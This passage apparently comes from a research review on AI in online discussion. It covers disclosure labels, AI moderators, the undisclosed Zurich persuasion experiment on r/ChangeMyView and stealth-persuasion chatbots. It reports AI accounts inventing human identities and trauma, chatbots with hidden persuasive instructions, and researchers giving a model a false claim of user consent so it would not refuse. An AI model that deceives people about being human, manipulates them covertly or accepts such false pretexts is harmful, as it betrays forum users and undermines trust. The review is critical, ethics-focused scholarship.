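*Beyond Moderation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, describes a method called Dynamic Deliberation. Participants discuss an issue, then vote on a consensus statement an AI has drafted. The AI then sets the agenda for the next round by proposing specific points to refine or extend the emerging agreement. For instance, if the immigration thread had endorsed deciding asylum claims within six months, the AI might ask what should happen to people whose claims fail.

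*Beyond Moderation* reports that AI facilitation made conversations more nuanced, and that participants preferred both these conversations and their outcomes. The effects were strongest among people who started with the most extreme views. This is encouraging because a method that pleased only moderates would do little for a polarized forum. But people can prefer a conversation without agreeing more with their opponents or liking them more.

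The Stanford platform also shows each user how other users' opinions are distributed, according to The Stanford Daily's *HAI’s Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC*. It openly gives users accurate information about what the group thinks, whereas synthetic consensus misrepresents it. A simpler tool directs people to other users' comments. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) describes a test of such a tool on adhocracy+, a public participation platform, where it increased participation and did not reduce users' sense of autonomy.

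Even a labelled facilitator can steer a discussion. An AI that always picks the most promising area of agreement could keep the immigration thread on processing times and never let it reach the question of who should have to leave. Participants would know that an AI chose the questions, but not that it was avoiding one. To be fully open, the operator would also have to publish the rule the AI uses to choose questions.

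### The same bot with and without a label

*LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) reports two randomized chatroom experiments with 1,786 and 2,611 people in the UK. Groups of four or five spent ten minutes discussing whether health care should use AI. In some groups, a bot built on a GPT model compared the conversation with a list of arguments the researchers had compiled from a survey of 66 experts. After two, five and eight minutes, it picked an argument nobody had mentioned and posted it as "Have you considered…?" with a short explanation.

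In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned groups to see the bot as "Alex", as though it were another participant, or as "Alex (Moderator)". The second experiment added "Alex (AI Participant)" and "Alex (AI Moderator)". Both experiments included a comparison group with no bot. The main outcome was how many different arguments from the list each human participant used.

| How the bot appeared | Effect in experiment 1 (SD) | Effect in experiment 2 (SD) |
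|---|---|---|
| Moderator | 0.33* | 0.23* |
| AI moderator | – | 0.15* |
| Participant | 0.16* | −0.01 |
| AI participant | – | 0.06 |

\* Statistically significant at the 5% level.

The bot widened the range of arguments, most clearly when it appeared as a moderator. In the second experiment, groups raised 15.4 different arguments on average without the bot, 17.4 when it was labelled a moderator, and 16.6 when it was labelled an AI moderator. When it posed as an ordinary participant, the version most like a covert account, it had a smaller effect in the first experiment and none in the second, so posing as a fellow citizen gave it no advantage. "Alex (Moderator)" also hid that it was an AI, but it disclosed its role in the conversation.

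The AI label made no statistically significant difference in either role. It lowered the moderator's effect by 0.08 SD and raised the participant's by 0.08 SD, each with a standard error (the typical chance error in an estimate) of about 0.06 SD. Averaged over both roles, the label's effect was almost exactly zero, give or take about 0.09 SD.

The lack of a significant difference does not show that the label had no effect, however. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of labelling the moderator runs from a loss of about 0.20 SD to a gain of about 0.04. A loss of 0.20 would have eliminated nearly all of the unlabelled moderator's effect of 0.23. If the label had halved the moderator's effect, an experiment of this size would have had slightly less than an even chance of detecting it, and a lower chance after correcting for the number of comparisons. An 80% chance would have required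 roughly 1,200 people in each condition instead of about 520. The experiment can therefore rule out a disclosure penalty much larger than the moderator's whole benefit, but not a smaller one that would still matter in practice.

Some participants may also have guessed that "Alex" was a bot even without the label, since it posted the same kind of question every time. If so, the label added little information, and the experiment would understate the drawbacks of disclosing a more convincing imitation.

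The bot had drawbacks with or without the label. In the second experiment, people in all four versions felt that participants had a less equal opportunity to contribute, although the bot did not measurably change how evenly they contributed. They also found the discussion less representative of different views in every version except plain "Alex". Leaving off the label might therefore have a small advantage, but the difference between plain "Alex" and "Alex (AI Participant)" on this measure was small enough to be due to chance.

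Vuk and colleagues did not measure polarization, and many people are still undecided about the study's topic, AI in health care. In a thread about immigration, an AI label might give one side a reason to dismiss any argument it didn't like.

In *AI-human hybrid conversations*, Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026) placed two kinds of AI agent in discussions among 221 students about harmless topics such as holiday meals. Generic agents mostly asked questions, while the others had invented personalities and talked about themselves. Among students who posted, 63% got no reply in threads without AI, compared with 27% in threads with generic agents and 21% in threads with agents with invented personalities. Students' own posts also became more varied, by about the same amount with both kinds of agent.

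Only the generic agents made students feel more heard (5.1 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.5 in the other two conditions). The main benefits therefore did not require a made-up life story. But students replied to each other more often with the invented personalities than with the generic agents (0.50 and 0.35 replies per person), so the human-like style may encourage people to talk among themselves. There were only nine threads, too few for firm conclusions about differences this small.

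### What labels do to trust and persuasion

Experiments with written messages have larger samples for each comparison and can better isolate the label's effect. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* describes one in which 1,601 Americans read GPT-4o's arguments for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. The difference between an AI label and no label was 0.1 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 2.0. Disclosure might therefore have reduced the persuasive effect by up to about a fifth, but probably not by more.

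The unlabelled messages in this experiment resemble forum comments more than a chatbot does. Of the people who saw no label, 39% thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest weren't sure. But the researchers chose policies that people don't feel strongly about, and the labels named an "expert" AI or a human policy expert, not an ordinary citizen. Older people were less persuaded by messages labelled as AI than by those labelled as human, so a forum with many older members might respond differently.

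Some earlier studies did find a penalty. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes one in which people rated identical arguments as less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-written. In another, people were more willing to act on a model's legal advice than on a lawyer's, but only when they didn't know the source. Lower ratings don't necessarily mean less influence, because people can call a message unconvincing and still change their minds. The legal advice study is harder to dismiss because it measured people's willingness to act.

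Newer studies also find that warnings can change people's trust in AI without much change in its influence on them, and vice versa. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a plain AI label had no significant effect on how people saw a flattering chatbot. A warning that it tended to flatter lowered their trust in it by 0.11 to 0.18 SD but did little to make them resist its advice. By contrast, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 people in which warnings made AI less politically persuasive without measurably lowering people's general trust in the technology.

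Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment fits the second result, because their chatbot lost about half its influence when people read its instructions. Their test of the plain AI label was also stricter than most, because they set out to show that the label made practically no difference. They ruled out any effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction, compared with a total shift of about 13 points. They caution that labels might still matter in feeds.

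Labeling AI messages might even help an operator who wants to calm a thread. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes four experiments by Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek in which everyone read the same arguments against their own position. People who believed an AI had produced the arguments were more open to them, and more willing to share them, than people who believed a person had. In the last experiment, they were also less hostile toward the other side.

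The researchers attribute this to people seeing AI as well informed, unbiased and not trying to persuade anyone. The last belief would be false of an AI account meant to reduce polarization. An operator who disclosed the AI but hid its instructions would benefit from that false belief, which the label itself encourages. Labelling alone is therefore a poor safeguard against covert steering, though better than nothing.

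### Finding out afterwards

Participants in these labelling experiments learned about the AI before or while they formed their opinions. Members of a forum with a covert AI account would find out, if at all, only after they had confided in it, argued with it or thanked it. They could react quite differently from the participants, who were largely indifferent to the label.

Researchers who deceive participants usually have to tell them at the end, which lets the researchers study the reaction. In an experiment on romance scams reported in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), people chatted with two partners and then learned that one had been an AI designed to win their trust. The researchers asked how surprised they were and whether knowing would have changed what they had written. The second question would be just as useful in a forum experiment. If many participants said yes, the calm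 of the discussion would have depended partly on their mistaken belief that everyone was human.

A debriefing is still a mild way to find out about a deception. Participants had agreed to join a study, an ethics board had approved the deception, and the researchers reveal it quickly. Members of a forum might instead learn from a journalist that an account they had known for months was fake, and they would then have to wonder which other accounts were fake too.

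In Chakraborty and colleagues' experiment, hiding the AI also made students suspect other students. In threads without an AI, 61% thought that one was taking part, about the same share as in threads that had one. If a forum reliably labelled its AI agents, members would have less reason to doubt everyone else.

The risk of discovery also matters to an operator who cares only about results. Suppose that hiding the AI makes members 2 points warmer toward each other than a labelled AI would, and that being found out then makes them 10 points colder. Hiding it then gives a better result on average only if the chance of discovery is below 20%. Both figures are invented, but the experiments on labels suggest that the gain is often small. There is much less evidence about the size of the loss.

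### Does it only work if hidden?

AI doesn't seem to need to be hidden to help with rewording, drafting and setting the agenda. People who knew they were using an AI accepted its wording, endorsed its statements and preferred the discussions it had guided. The exception is the rewording experiment on gun laws, where the partners apparently didn't know an AI was involved. Disclosure could still put some people off taking part.

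Adding missing arguments also seems to work when the AI is disclosed, though Vuk and colleagues' experiment does not rule out a real loss of effectiveness when a moderator discloses that it is an AI. The quality of an argument about processing times or medical errors does not depend on who makes it, and people can judge the argument for themselves.

Disclosure should weaken an AI's message most when its persuasiveness depends on who appears to be sending it, as with the concession from a supposed supporter of deportations. A labelled AI could report that some supporters would concede the same point, or openly play the part of one, as Kim and colleagues' chatbot did with some success. But it could not itself be evidence that such people exist. Vuk and colleagues' chatroom experiment did not test this, because its unlabelled AI participant claimed no political identity and offered no personal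 testimony.

The loss should be greater still for an operator who imitates a crowd, as EvoCorps did with its amplifier accounts. None of these experiments compared several coordinated accounts with and without a notice that one operator ran them all. Such a notice would presumably remove most of the social proof, so "it only works if hidden" is most plausible for this role. If that is true, imitating a crowd fails the publicity test, which requires that a policy still work when the people subject to it know about it.

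## The undisclosed AI experiment on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a busy Reddit forum, without telling its members, its moderators or Reddit. Nobody there knew that the accounts were AI, that one team ran them all, or who that team was. Members expected arguments, which are the forum's purpose, but they didn't expect to be part of an experiment.

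The study tested hidden persuasion, although it belonged to a project on whether AI could reduce polarization in political discussion. Its accounts argued against whatever view each person had posted and didn't try to bring people together, so a test of a depolarizing AI in a real forum is still missing.

### How the accounts worked

On r/ChangeMyView, which has almost four million users, people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Every direct reply must question at least one part of the opinion. Posters award a delta (∆) to replies that change their view.

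The researchers, who have remained anonymous, described their method in a draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* For each new post, the system worked as follows:

1. A language model with web search skipped the post if a good answer would require knowledge of events after 2023.
2. The system randomly assigned the post to one of three conditions, balancing them by topic and by how hard the posts were to read.
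3. In the personalized condition, a model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation.
4. The system generated 16 candidate replies.
5. Another model compared the candidates in a knockout tournament until one was left.
6. An account posted the winner, usually after about 15 minutes. The researchers say that one of them reviewed every comment for harmful content.

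In the generic condition, the models received only the post. Both the generic and the personalized replies came from a combination of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, all now more than two years old. The third condition, "community aligned", used a version of GPT-4o further trained on comments that had earned deltas, so that it would pick up the forum's style.

The profiling step involved a second deception. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the researchers told the model in its instructions that the users had given informed consent and donated their data, and that it needn't worry about ethics or privacy. None of the users had consented, and the researchers presumably included this claim so that the model wouldn't refuse.

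### How often people awarded a delta

For each condition, the researchers divided the number of comments that earned a delta by the total number of comments. They compared each rate with those of individual forum users over the previous year, including a group of experts who had earned at least 30 deltas.

| Condition | Deltas per comment | 95% confidence interval | Percentile among users | Percentile among experts |
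|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 0.18 | 0.13–0.25 | 99th | 98th |
| Generic | 0.17 | 0.12–0.23 | 98th | 96th |
| Community aligned | 0.09 | 0.05–0.14 | 88th | 75th |
| Human baseline | 0.03 | 0.02–0.03 | – | – |

The researchers concluded that the AI was three to six times as persuasive as people. Random assignment covered only the three AI conditions, however, so this comparison is weaker than it looks. Among those conditions, profiling, one of the most intrusive parts of the experiment, made no detectable difference. The personalized condition's success rate was about one percentage point higher than the generic condition's, and if the groups were of roughly equal size, the true difference could be anything from 7 points lower to 10 points higher.

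The human baseline is the average for all direct replies from ordinary users, many of which were probably hasty or came after the poster had stopped reading. The researchers say that their results hold after adjusting for how soon a comment appeared, but the AI also had the advantage of posting the best of 16 drafts, when people post their first. The personalized and generic accounts also outperformed nearly all the experts, who are a fairer comparison, but the accounts could invent whatever life story suited the argument, which an honest expert can't do.

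The researchers also discarded more than half of their data. The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the analysis covers only the 478 that nobody had deleted. If people who disliked being challenged were more likely to delete their posts, the remaining posters were unusually easy to persuade. A pessimistic estimate assumes that none of the deleted posts led to a delta and that deletions were equally common in all three conditions:

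adjusted rate = observed rate × (478 ÷ 1,061)

This gives rates of about 0.08, 0.08 and 0.04. All three are still above the human baseline, although that baseline might also fall if it left out deleted posts. The AI therefore probably outperformed the average commenter, but the claim that it did six times as well is much less certain.

### Why the totals differ

The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments and 137 deltas. The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025) reports about 1,700 comments, and an archive the moderators later released contains 1,532. These figures probably count different things. The researchers' figure of 1,061 counts posts and comes from a draft written while the experiment was still running. The archive includes comments from five Reddit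 forums, and some comments may have disappeared before anyone compiled it. Follow-up replies can't explain much of the difference, because the archive has almost exactly one comment per thread.

The number of accounts also varies. The researchers told forum members that they had started with 34 accounts, but that Reddit shadow-banned 21 of them within two weeks, hiding their posts from other users. The other 13 averaged 10 to 15 posts a day, presumably combined, or about 1,200 to 1,800 over four months. Some of the larger totals may include hidden comments, which couldn't earn a delta.

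The AI's 1,783 comments earned 137 deltas, a rate of 7.7%, which is nearly three times the human baseline. If the three conditions were about equal in size, the 478 analysed posts produced roughly 70 deltas (15%) and the other 1,300 comments produced about 67 (5%). The published rates therefore come from the part of the experiment in which the AI did best.

The shadow bans also complicate the researchers' claim that AI accounts could blend in unnoticed. The researchers wrote that users never raised concerns that the comments might be AI-generated, but Reddit had hidden most of the accounts almost immediately. A Reddit spokesperson said the company had identified most of them before the researchers came forward, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

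### Persuasion without a direction

Users award a delta to publicly credit a comment with changing their view, at least in part. In the researchers' example, a poster argues that teachers of hard-to-staff subjects should earn more than other teachers. Someone suggests raising pay for all teachers instead, and the poster agrees and awards a delta. Nobody checked whether people who awarded deltas still held their new views a week later. These people had also come to the forum asking for counterarguments, so they were probably easier to persuade than people in an ordinary political thread.

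Deltas are a poor measure of depolarization, mainly because they don't show which way a view moved. A poster might award one after moving from 7 to 5 on the seven-point immigration scale, which is more moderate, or from 4 to 6, which is more extreme. Arguing against each person's position can narrow the gap between two camps if most people start near the ends of the scale, and Hruschka and Appel's chatbots made polarized views less extreme this way. But the Zurich team didn't measure posters' positions before and after the exchanges, or how they felt about their opponents. Some of the accounts also took extreme positions. The Decoder describes one that argued for killing people born with severe disabilities.

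Nor did the experiment include accounts with an AI label, so it can't show whether secrecy made the comments more persuasive.

### What the accounts wrote

The archive let other researchers examine what the accounts had written. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Kokil Jaidka and Saifuddin Ahmed report how often various tactics appeared in the 1,532 comments from 33 accounts.

| Content of the comment | Share of comments |
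|---|---|
| Disagreement, correction or reframing | 93.3% |
| Appeal to outside sources | 74.8% |
| Concession or partial agreement | 72.6% |
| Claim of personal experience | 64.7% |
| Reference to the other person's identity | 46.1% |
| Claim to an identity | 42.9% |

The amount of disagreement isn't surprising, because the forum requires direct replies to challenge the post. Most comments also conceded something, so the accounts often combined agreement with an objection. It is more troubling that 64.7% of the comments claimed personal experience. An AI has no personal experience of working in a hospital or growing up poor, so if the coding is right, 991 comments contained a fabrication.

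Some of these fabrications were serious. In a thread about sexual violence against men, the account flippitjiBBer claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape and gave details of the abuse. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes a second account, which criticized the Black Lives Matter movement "as a Black man," and a third, which claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. According to The Decoder, an account arguing against a ban on paid surrogacy said it had been a surrogate mother. If the researchers did review every comment, they considered these acceptable. Readers couldn't tell that a language model had invented these people, so the comments raise the problem of fabricated contact in a real forum.

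Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to classify the comments. They checked a small sample of 100 of its decisions about identity and found no systematic errors. Their finding that the accounts cited authorities and disagreed far more than human commenters is less certain, because it relies on earlier studies of the forum for comparison, not on human replies in the same threads. The archive doesn't record each comment's experimental condition, so readers can't tell whether personalization led to more invented identities. The analysis also doesn't show whether the invented identities earned more deltas.

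### How the forum, Reddit and the university reacted

The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after they finished collecting data. They apologized for breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI but argued that the subject's importance justified doing so. The moderators complained to the university and waited for its response before telling members on 26 April.

The CMV Mod Team (2025) wrote in its announcement, *META*, that it would have refused permission if the researchers had asked. The moderators also accused the researchers of changing the study without a new ethics review. According to the moderators, the ethics committee had authorized "values based arguments", but the researchers switched to personalized arguments and specially trained models. The moderators asked for a public apology, an internal review of the approval and a rule that researchers must get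 moderators' permission before interacting with users. They also wanted the university to advise against publication.

The university first told the moderators that it had investigated and formally warned the lead researcher, but had no legal authority to prevent publication. It also thought that suppressing the results would be disproportionate, because the study had produced important insights at minimal risk.

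Reddit responded much more harshly. On 28 April its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands against the university and the researchers. Reddit banned the accounts. Within days the university said the researchers had decided not to publish. In a post to r/ChangeMyView quoted by Research Live, the researchers offered a "full and deeply felt apology" and said they had acted in good faith. They also said they had permanently stopped using the data.

 

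The researchers' draft states that the ethics committee approved the study, but the committee's role is less clear than that suggests. The university told Retraction Watch (*AI-Reddit study leader gets warning*, 2025) that in April 2024 the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and recommended that the researchers justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers ignored the last recommendation and told participants nothing until the experiment was over. The committee had no power to stop them because its recommendations weren't binding.

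It is also unclear who was responsible. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university said that the lead researcher left in September 2024 and started the experiment afterwards, and that no Zurich researchers or students were involved while it ran. That is hard to reconcile with the university's formal warning and with the researchers' use of its approval number when they contacted the moderators. Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling but hadn't decided whether to investigate the university or the individuals.

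The university's ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand. Reddit said it had improved its detection tools. No outcome of Reddit's legal demands or of a data protection investigation appears to be public.

There is little evidence about how the discovery affected the forum. Logan MacGregor, a moderator, told The Washington Post that he felt violated, as he had joined because the forum seemed "a safe human place for the exchange of ideas". He also thought the researchers were well-meaning and right about the dangers of AI. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University asks whether people will still trust that they aren't talking to bots, and whether the forum can do its job if they don't. Members left about 1,500 comments on the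 announcement, but people who comment often feel more strongly than those who don't. Measuring the loss of trust would have required surveys of members before and after the announcement.

### When researchers may proceed without consent

Informed consent means agreeing to take part in a study while knowing what will be done and why. Researchers can sometimes deceive participants who have consented to a study, for instance by describing an experiment on fake news as one about news in general. Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, whose work Swissinfo discusses, accept this because people who expect false information may behave differently. But they think participants should know from the outset that they are taking part in research, which the people on r/ChangeMyView did not know.

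In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst describes what an ethics committee should check before allowing a study without prior consent:

1. The study exposes people only to the kinds of risk they face in daily life.
2. No other scientific method can answer the question.
3. The knowledge gained is worth the loss of consent.
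4. Researchers tell participants as soon as possible afterwards, explain why, and let them withdraw their data.

Research within a community also needs community consent, permission the group gives through its rules or moderators. Hurst describes this as the consent of the community's authority and compares the moderators to a school's administration, which researchers would ask before studying pupils.

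The university judged the risks minimal, and the researchers pointed out that the forum's users ask for arguments against their views. They also called their share of the discussion negligible, since the forum gets about 7,000 posts a day. But users had not asked for invented testimony, and the small share matters little to someone who confided in a fake survivor of abuse. Hurst thinks that posing as a trauma counsellor probably meant the study was not low-risk, though an ethics committee might not have foreseen it.

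The researchers' best argument that they had no alternative to secrecy is that people who have agreed to an experiment may be on their guard, while the targets of a real influence campaign are not. They concluded that only a study of people who were unaware of it could show what malicious accounts might achieve. This is a good reason to hide some things from participants, but it doesn't explain why the accounts had to claim to be rape survivors, or why the moderators couldn't know. The researchers probably didn't ask the moderators because they expected a refusal, which doesn't justify going ahead without their consent.

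Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, told The Washington Post that high social value can justify deception in research. The experiment's question had such value because evidence about covert AI persuasion could help platforms defend themselves, but the missing posts and weak human comparison made the findings less valuable. Dominique Sprumont, who heads a Swiss research ethics commission, told Swissinfo that "bad science is bad ethics", because a study that can't answer its question produces no benefit to weigh against the harm.

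The researchers at first disclosed the experiment only to the moderators, and affected users learned of it from the moderators' announcement more than a month later. These users could not withdraw their data before the researchers drafted their results. The study therefore failed the requirement for community consent outright and did poorly on the other four, although the university would dispute the assessment of risk.

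Whether to publish the results was a separate question, because withholding them couldn't undo the deception. The moderators argued that publication would reward the researchers and encourage similar experiments. The university thought useful knowledge shouldn't be wasted. The outcome served neither aim very well, because the press reported the headline figures anyway and other researchers can't check them against the full data.

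Some of the study's harshest critics still support experiments on platforms. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias call the study unethical and say it wronged the people it may have manipulated, the marginalized groups it impersonated, the forum and other scientists. But they also want regulators and technology companies to support transparent experiments, which can help make platforms safer.

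### Studies that kept consent

The moderators pointed to OpenAI, which had used a downloaded copy of r/ChangeMyView to test how persuasive its models were. A model can write replies to old posts without anyone in the forum encountering them. But the original posters can't respond, so the test measures how persuasive a reply seems to someone else.

Using an archive doesn't settle every ethical question either. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes how researchers retracted a paper based on public posts after the community they had studied complained. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026), a study of how Wikipedia editors identify AI-written text, followed Wikipedia's policy against treating the site as a laboratory and guidance that allows researchers to analyse public data offline. The r/ChangeMyView moderators say they are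 happy to help researchers who ask first, and they keep a list of studies the forum has taken part in.

Studies with consenting participants can also provide better evidence on whether AI is more persuasive than people. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with professional canvassers and world championship debaters in 18,978 conversations. The AI was reliably more persuasive, even when the experts had researched the issues in advance and could earn £1,000 bonuses. These experts were much stronger opponents than the average Reddit commenter.

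Other studies have hidden the AI's aim from people who agreed to take part. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some conditions, the model had a hidden incentive that was either harmful (such as promoting risky investments) or beneficial. An ethics board approved the deception, the researchers avoided high-stakes subjects, and participants learned about the incentive at the end. The results are also a warning for platforms, because most of the existing tools the study tested for detecting manipulative language couldn't predict how much people's beliefs would change.

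*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes a more open approach. The researchers did not hide from participants that they were talking to an AI, and the consent form warned that the information they received might be inaccurate.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) is the most direct reply to the argument about realism. Kalla gave some of 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Participants had consented and knew that they might encounter persuasive information, but not when or on what subject. Over eight weeks, the chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (SD), about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation (0.36 SD). People on r/ChangeMyView had asked others to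 change their minds, which may explain the high delta rates there better than the power of hidden AI does.

| Design | What people agree to | What stays hidden | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline archive | No new participation | Nothing | Original posters can't respond |
| Hidden incentive (Shen and colleagues) | A study with an AI adviser | The AI's aim | One short private session |
| Stealth chatbot (Kalla) | Possible persuasion over several weeks | Its subject and timing | No group discussion |
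| Advance consent in a forum | Occasional unlabelled AI accounts | Which accounts are AI | Members may become suspicious |

The last design would come closest to testing covert steering in a forum. Moderators could ask members to consent to the possibility that a few accounts will be AI at some point in the next year. New members would have to consent before posting, and the accounts could follow strict limits, such as a ban on invented trauma. Researchers could then randomly assign threads to have a labelled AI, an unlabelled AI or no AI, measure both camps' positions and feelings, and reveal the accounts afterwards. Members would probably be more suspicious, which would make the unlabelled accounts less effective than fully secret ones. But in Chakraborty and colleagues' experiment, most students in threads without an AI already suspected that one was present, so the loss of realism might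 be smaller than the Zurich researchers feared.

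## Field experiments and observations on live platforms

Chen and colleagues, following the political scientist John Zaller, divide persuasion into two steps, since people must receive a message before they can accept it. Most experiments on AI persuasion guarantee the first step by paying people to read or chat. Field experiments study people who use a chatbot or a platform more or less for their own purposes, so they can show how often both steps happen.

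### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

The best evidence so far on hidden persuasion in ordinary use is the stealth chatbot experiment that Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Kalla reported in November 2026. The researchers built their own chatbot service, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, with the web search and voice features people expect from commercial products. They recruited registered voters in three American states and gave them four weeks to get used to it.

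They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For 1,422 of them, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. A control group of 1,106 kept the ordinary chatbot. The other 632 also kept the ordinary chatbot, but ended the study with one conversation in which a chatbot argued directly against their view.

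The hidden instruction allowed the chatbot to bring up basic income at most once in a conversation, in a sentence or two, and only if the person was already talking about something related, such as jobs, taxes or automation. The researchers chose basic income because it connects to many everyday subjects and few Americans have firm opinions about it.

Even so, the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the hidden-persuasion group's conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the people in that group had encountered the topic. The researchers then added an economics story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page, and by the end 60% of the group had encountered it.

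| | Hidden persuasion over eight weeks | One direct conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude (SD) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% confidence interval (SD) | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

The effect of hidden persuasion is barely distinguishable from zero, and the one-point shift in support for a monthly payment could easily be due to chance. The comparison somewhat favors the direct conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately and dropped a follow-up planned for four weeks later. In Chen and colleagues' immigration experiment, a little over half of a chatbot's effect remained after five weeks. If the direct conversation's effect faded at the same rate, about 0.2 SD would remain, around six times the effect of hidden persuasion.

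The average includes the 40% of people who never encountered the topic. A rough estimate for those who did is

effect per exposed person = average effect ÷ share exposed = 0.034 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.06 SD

This assumes that the hidden instruction had no effect on people with whom the chatbot never raised basic income. That seems reasonable, since it behaved like the ordinary chatbot with them. Kalla and colleagues' own estimate is 0.068 SD. They divide by 51 percentage points instead of 60%, because that is how much the instruction increased the share of people in the final survey who had heard the chatbot argue its assigned side.

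Either figure is less than a fifth of the effect of the direct conversation, so a lack of openings explains only part of the difference. People whose earlier chats had offered more openings later had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their views shifted no further. The hidden arguments were probably too slight. In conversations where basic income came up, the sentences naming it totaled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the direct conversation.

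### From a private assistant to a forum

Only 0.3% of conversations on the researchers' service concerned immigration, whereas the operator of a hidden forum account could post directly in threads about immigration, where everyone has chosen to read about it. The headline result may therefore greatly understate the effect such an account could have.

A smaller experiment in the same project is probably a better guide. Before the main study, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they had secretly instructed to present social media favourably to some people and to give others a balanced view. The favourable version shifted attitudes by 0.168 SD relative to the balanced one, about five times the main effect, and 0.10 SD remained three weeks later. Hidden persuasion thus worked better when the subject was already under discussion.

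Other differences would make a forum account less effective. Its readers haven't spent weeks using it as a helpful assistant, they can skip its comments, and they see other people's replies next to those comments. They also tend to have firmer opinions about immigration than most people have about basic income, and Kalla and colleagues expect smaller effects on more polarized issues.

The experiment also hid only the chatbot's aim. The chatbot argued for one side, whereas an account meant to reduce polarization would try to bring two sides together, so neither 0.034 nor 0.168 SD is an estimate of depolarization.

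### Accounts that confront hostile users

Researchers were using accounts with false identities to improve online behaviour long before language models could write the messages. In *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted*, Munger (2016) studied 242 white men on Twitter who had used a racist slur against another user. He replied to most of them from accounts he controlled, reminding them that "there are real people who are hurt" by such language, and sent no reply to the rest, who served as a control group.

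The accounts all sent the same message, but their cartoon avatars were either white or black, and they had either almost no followers or about 500, which Munger had bought. Only replies from apparently white men with many followers clearly reduced use of the slur. In the first week, the men who received them used it 0.26 fewer times a day than the control group. The difference was 0.11 over the first month, and two months later there was no detectable effect.

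This is some of the best evidence that a false identity can help. The reply worked when it seemed to come from a popular member of the offender's own group, and both the membership and the popularity were fake. The evidence is still thin because each condition had only about 50 people, and the experiment may have missed smaller effects from the other accounts. Among men who showed their real name or face, replies from a black account with few followers increased use of the slur, so an operator who chooses the wrong identity could make a thread worse.

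The men had not consented, and Munger did not tell them about the experiment afterwards. New York University's ethics board approved the study. Munger argued that Twitter users normally expect such replies, and that revealing a researcher's identity to known harassers would be dangerous.

Dominik Hangartner and colleagues later tested different messages on 1,350 Twitter users who had posted xenophobic content. Appeals to empathy worked, while humour and warnings about consequences had no consistent effect. According to the Immigration Policy Lab's *Empathy Helps Counter Hate Speech*, users who received an empathetic reply posted about a third fewer racist or xenophobic comments than the control group. That reduction was only about 0.1 standard deviations, presumably because some users post far more hate than others.

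A follow-up, *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups*, randomly assigned four kinds of reply to the senders of 2,102 xenophobic tweets. The three that centred on a minority's perspective reduced hate speech. This research on counterspeech, meaning replies that urge people to reconsider hateful posts, measures what hostile people write, not whether their feelings toward other groups improve.

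Empathy may not be necessary. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* examined more than 130,000 discussions on German Twitter, starting in 2015, when large numbers of refugees were arriving. The least hate followed when people stated an opinion without insulting anyone, even if they offered no facts. The study was observational, so people may have been more inclined to reply calmly in discussions that were already calm. But if polite disagreement does help, ordinary users can provide it without AI.

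### Replies written by AI

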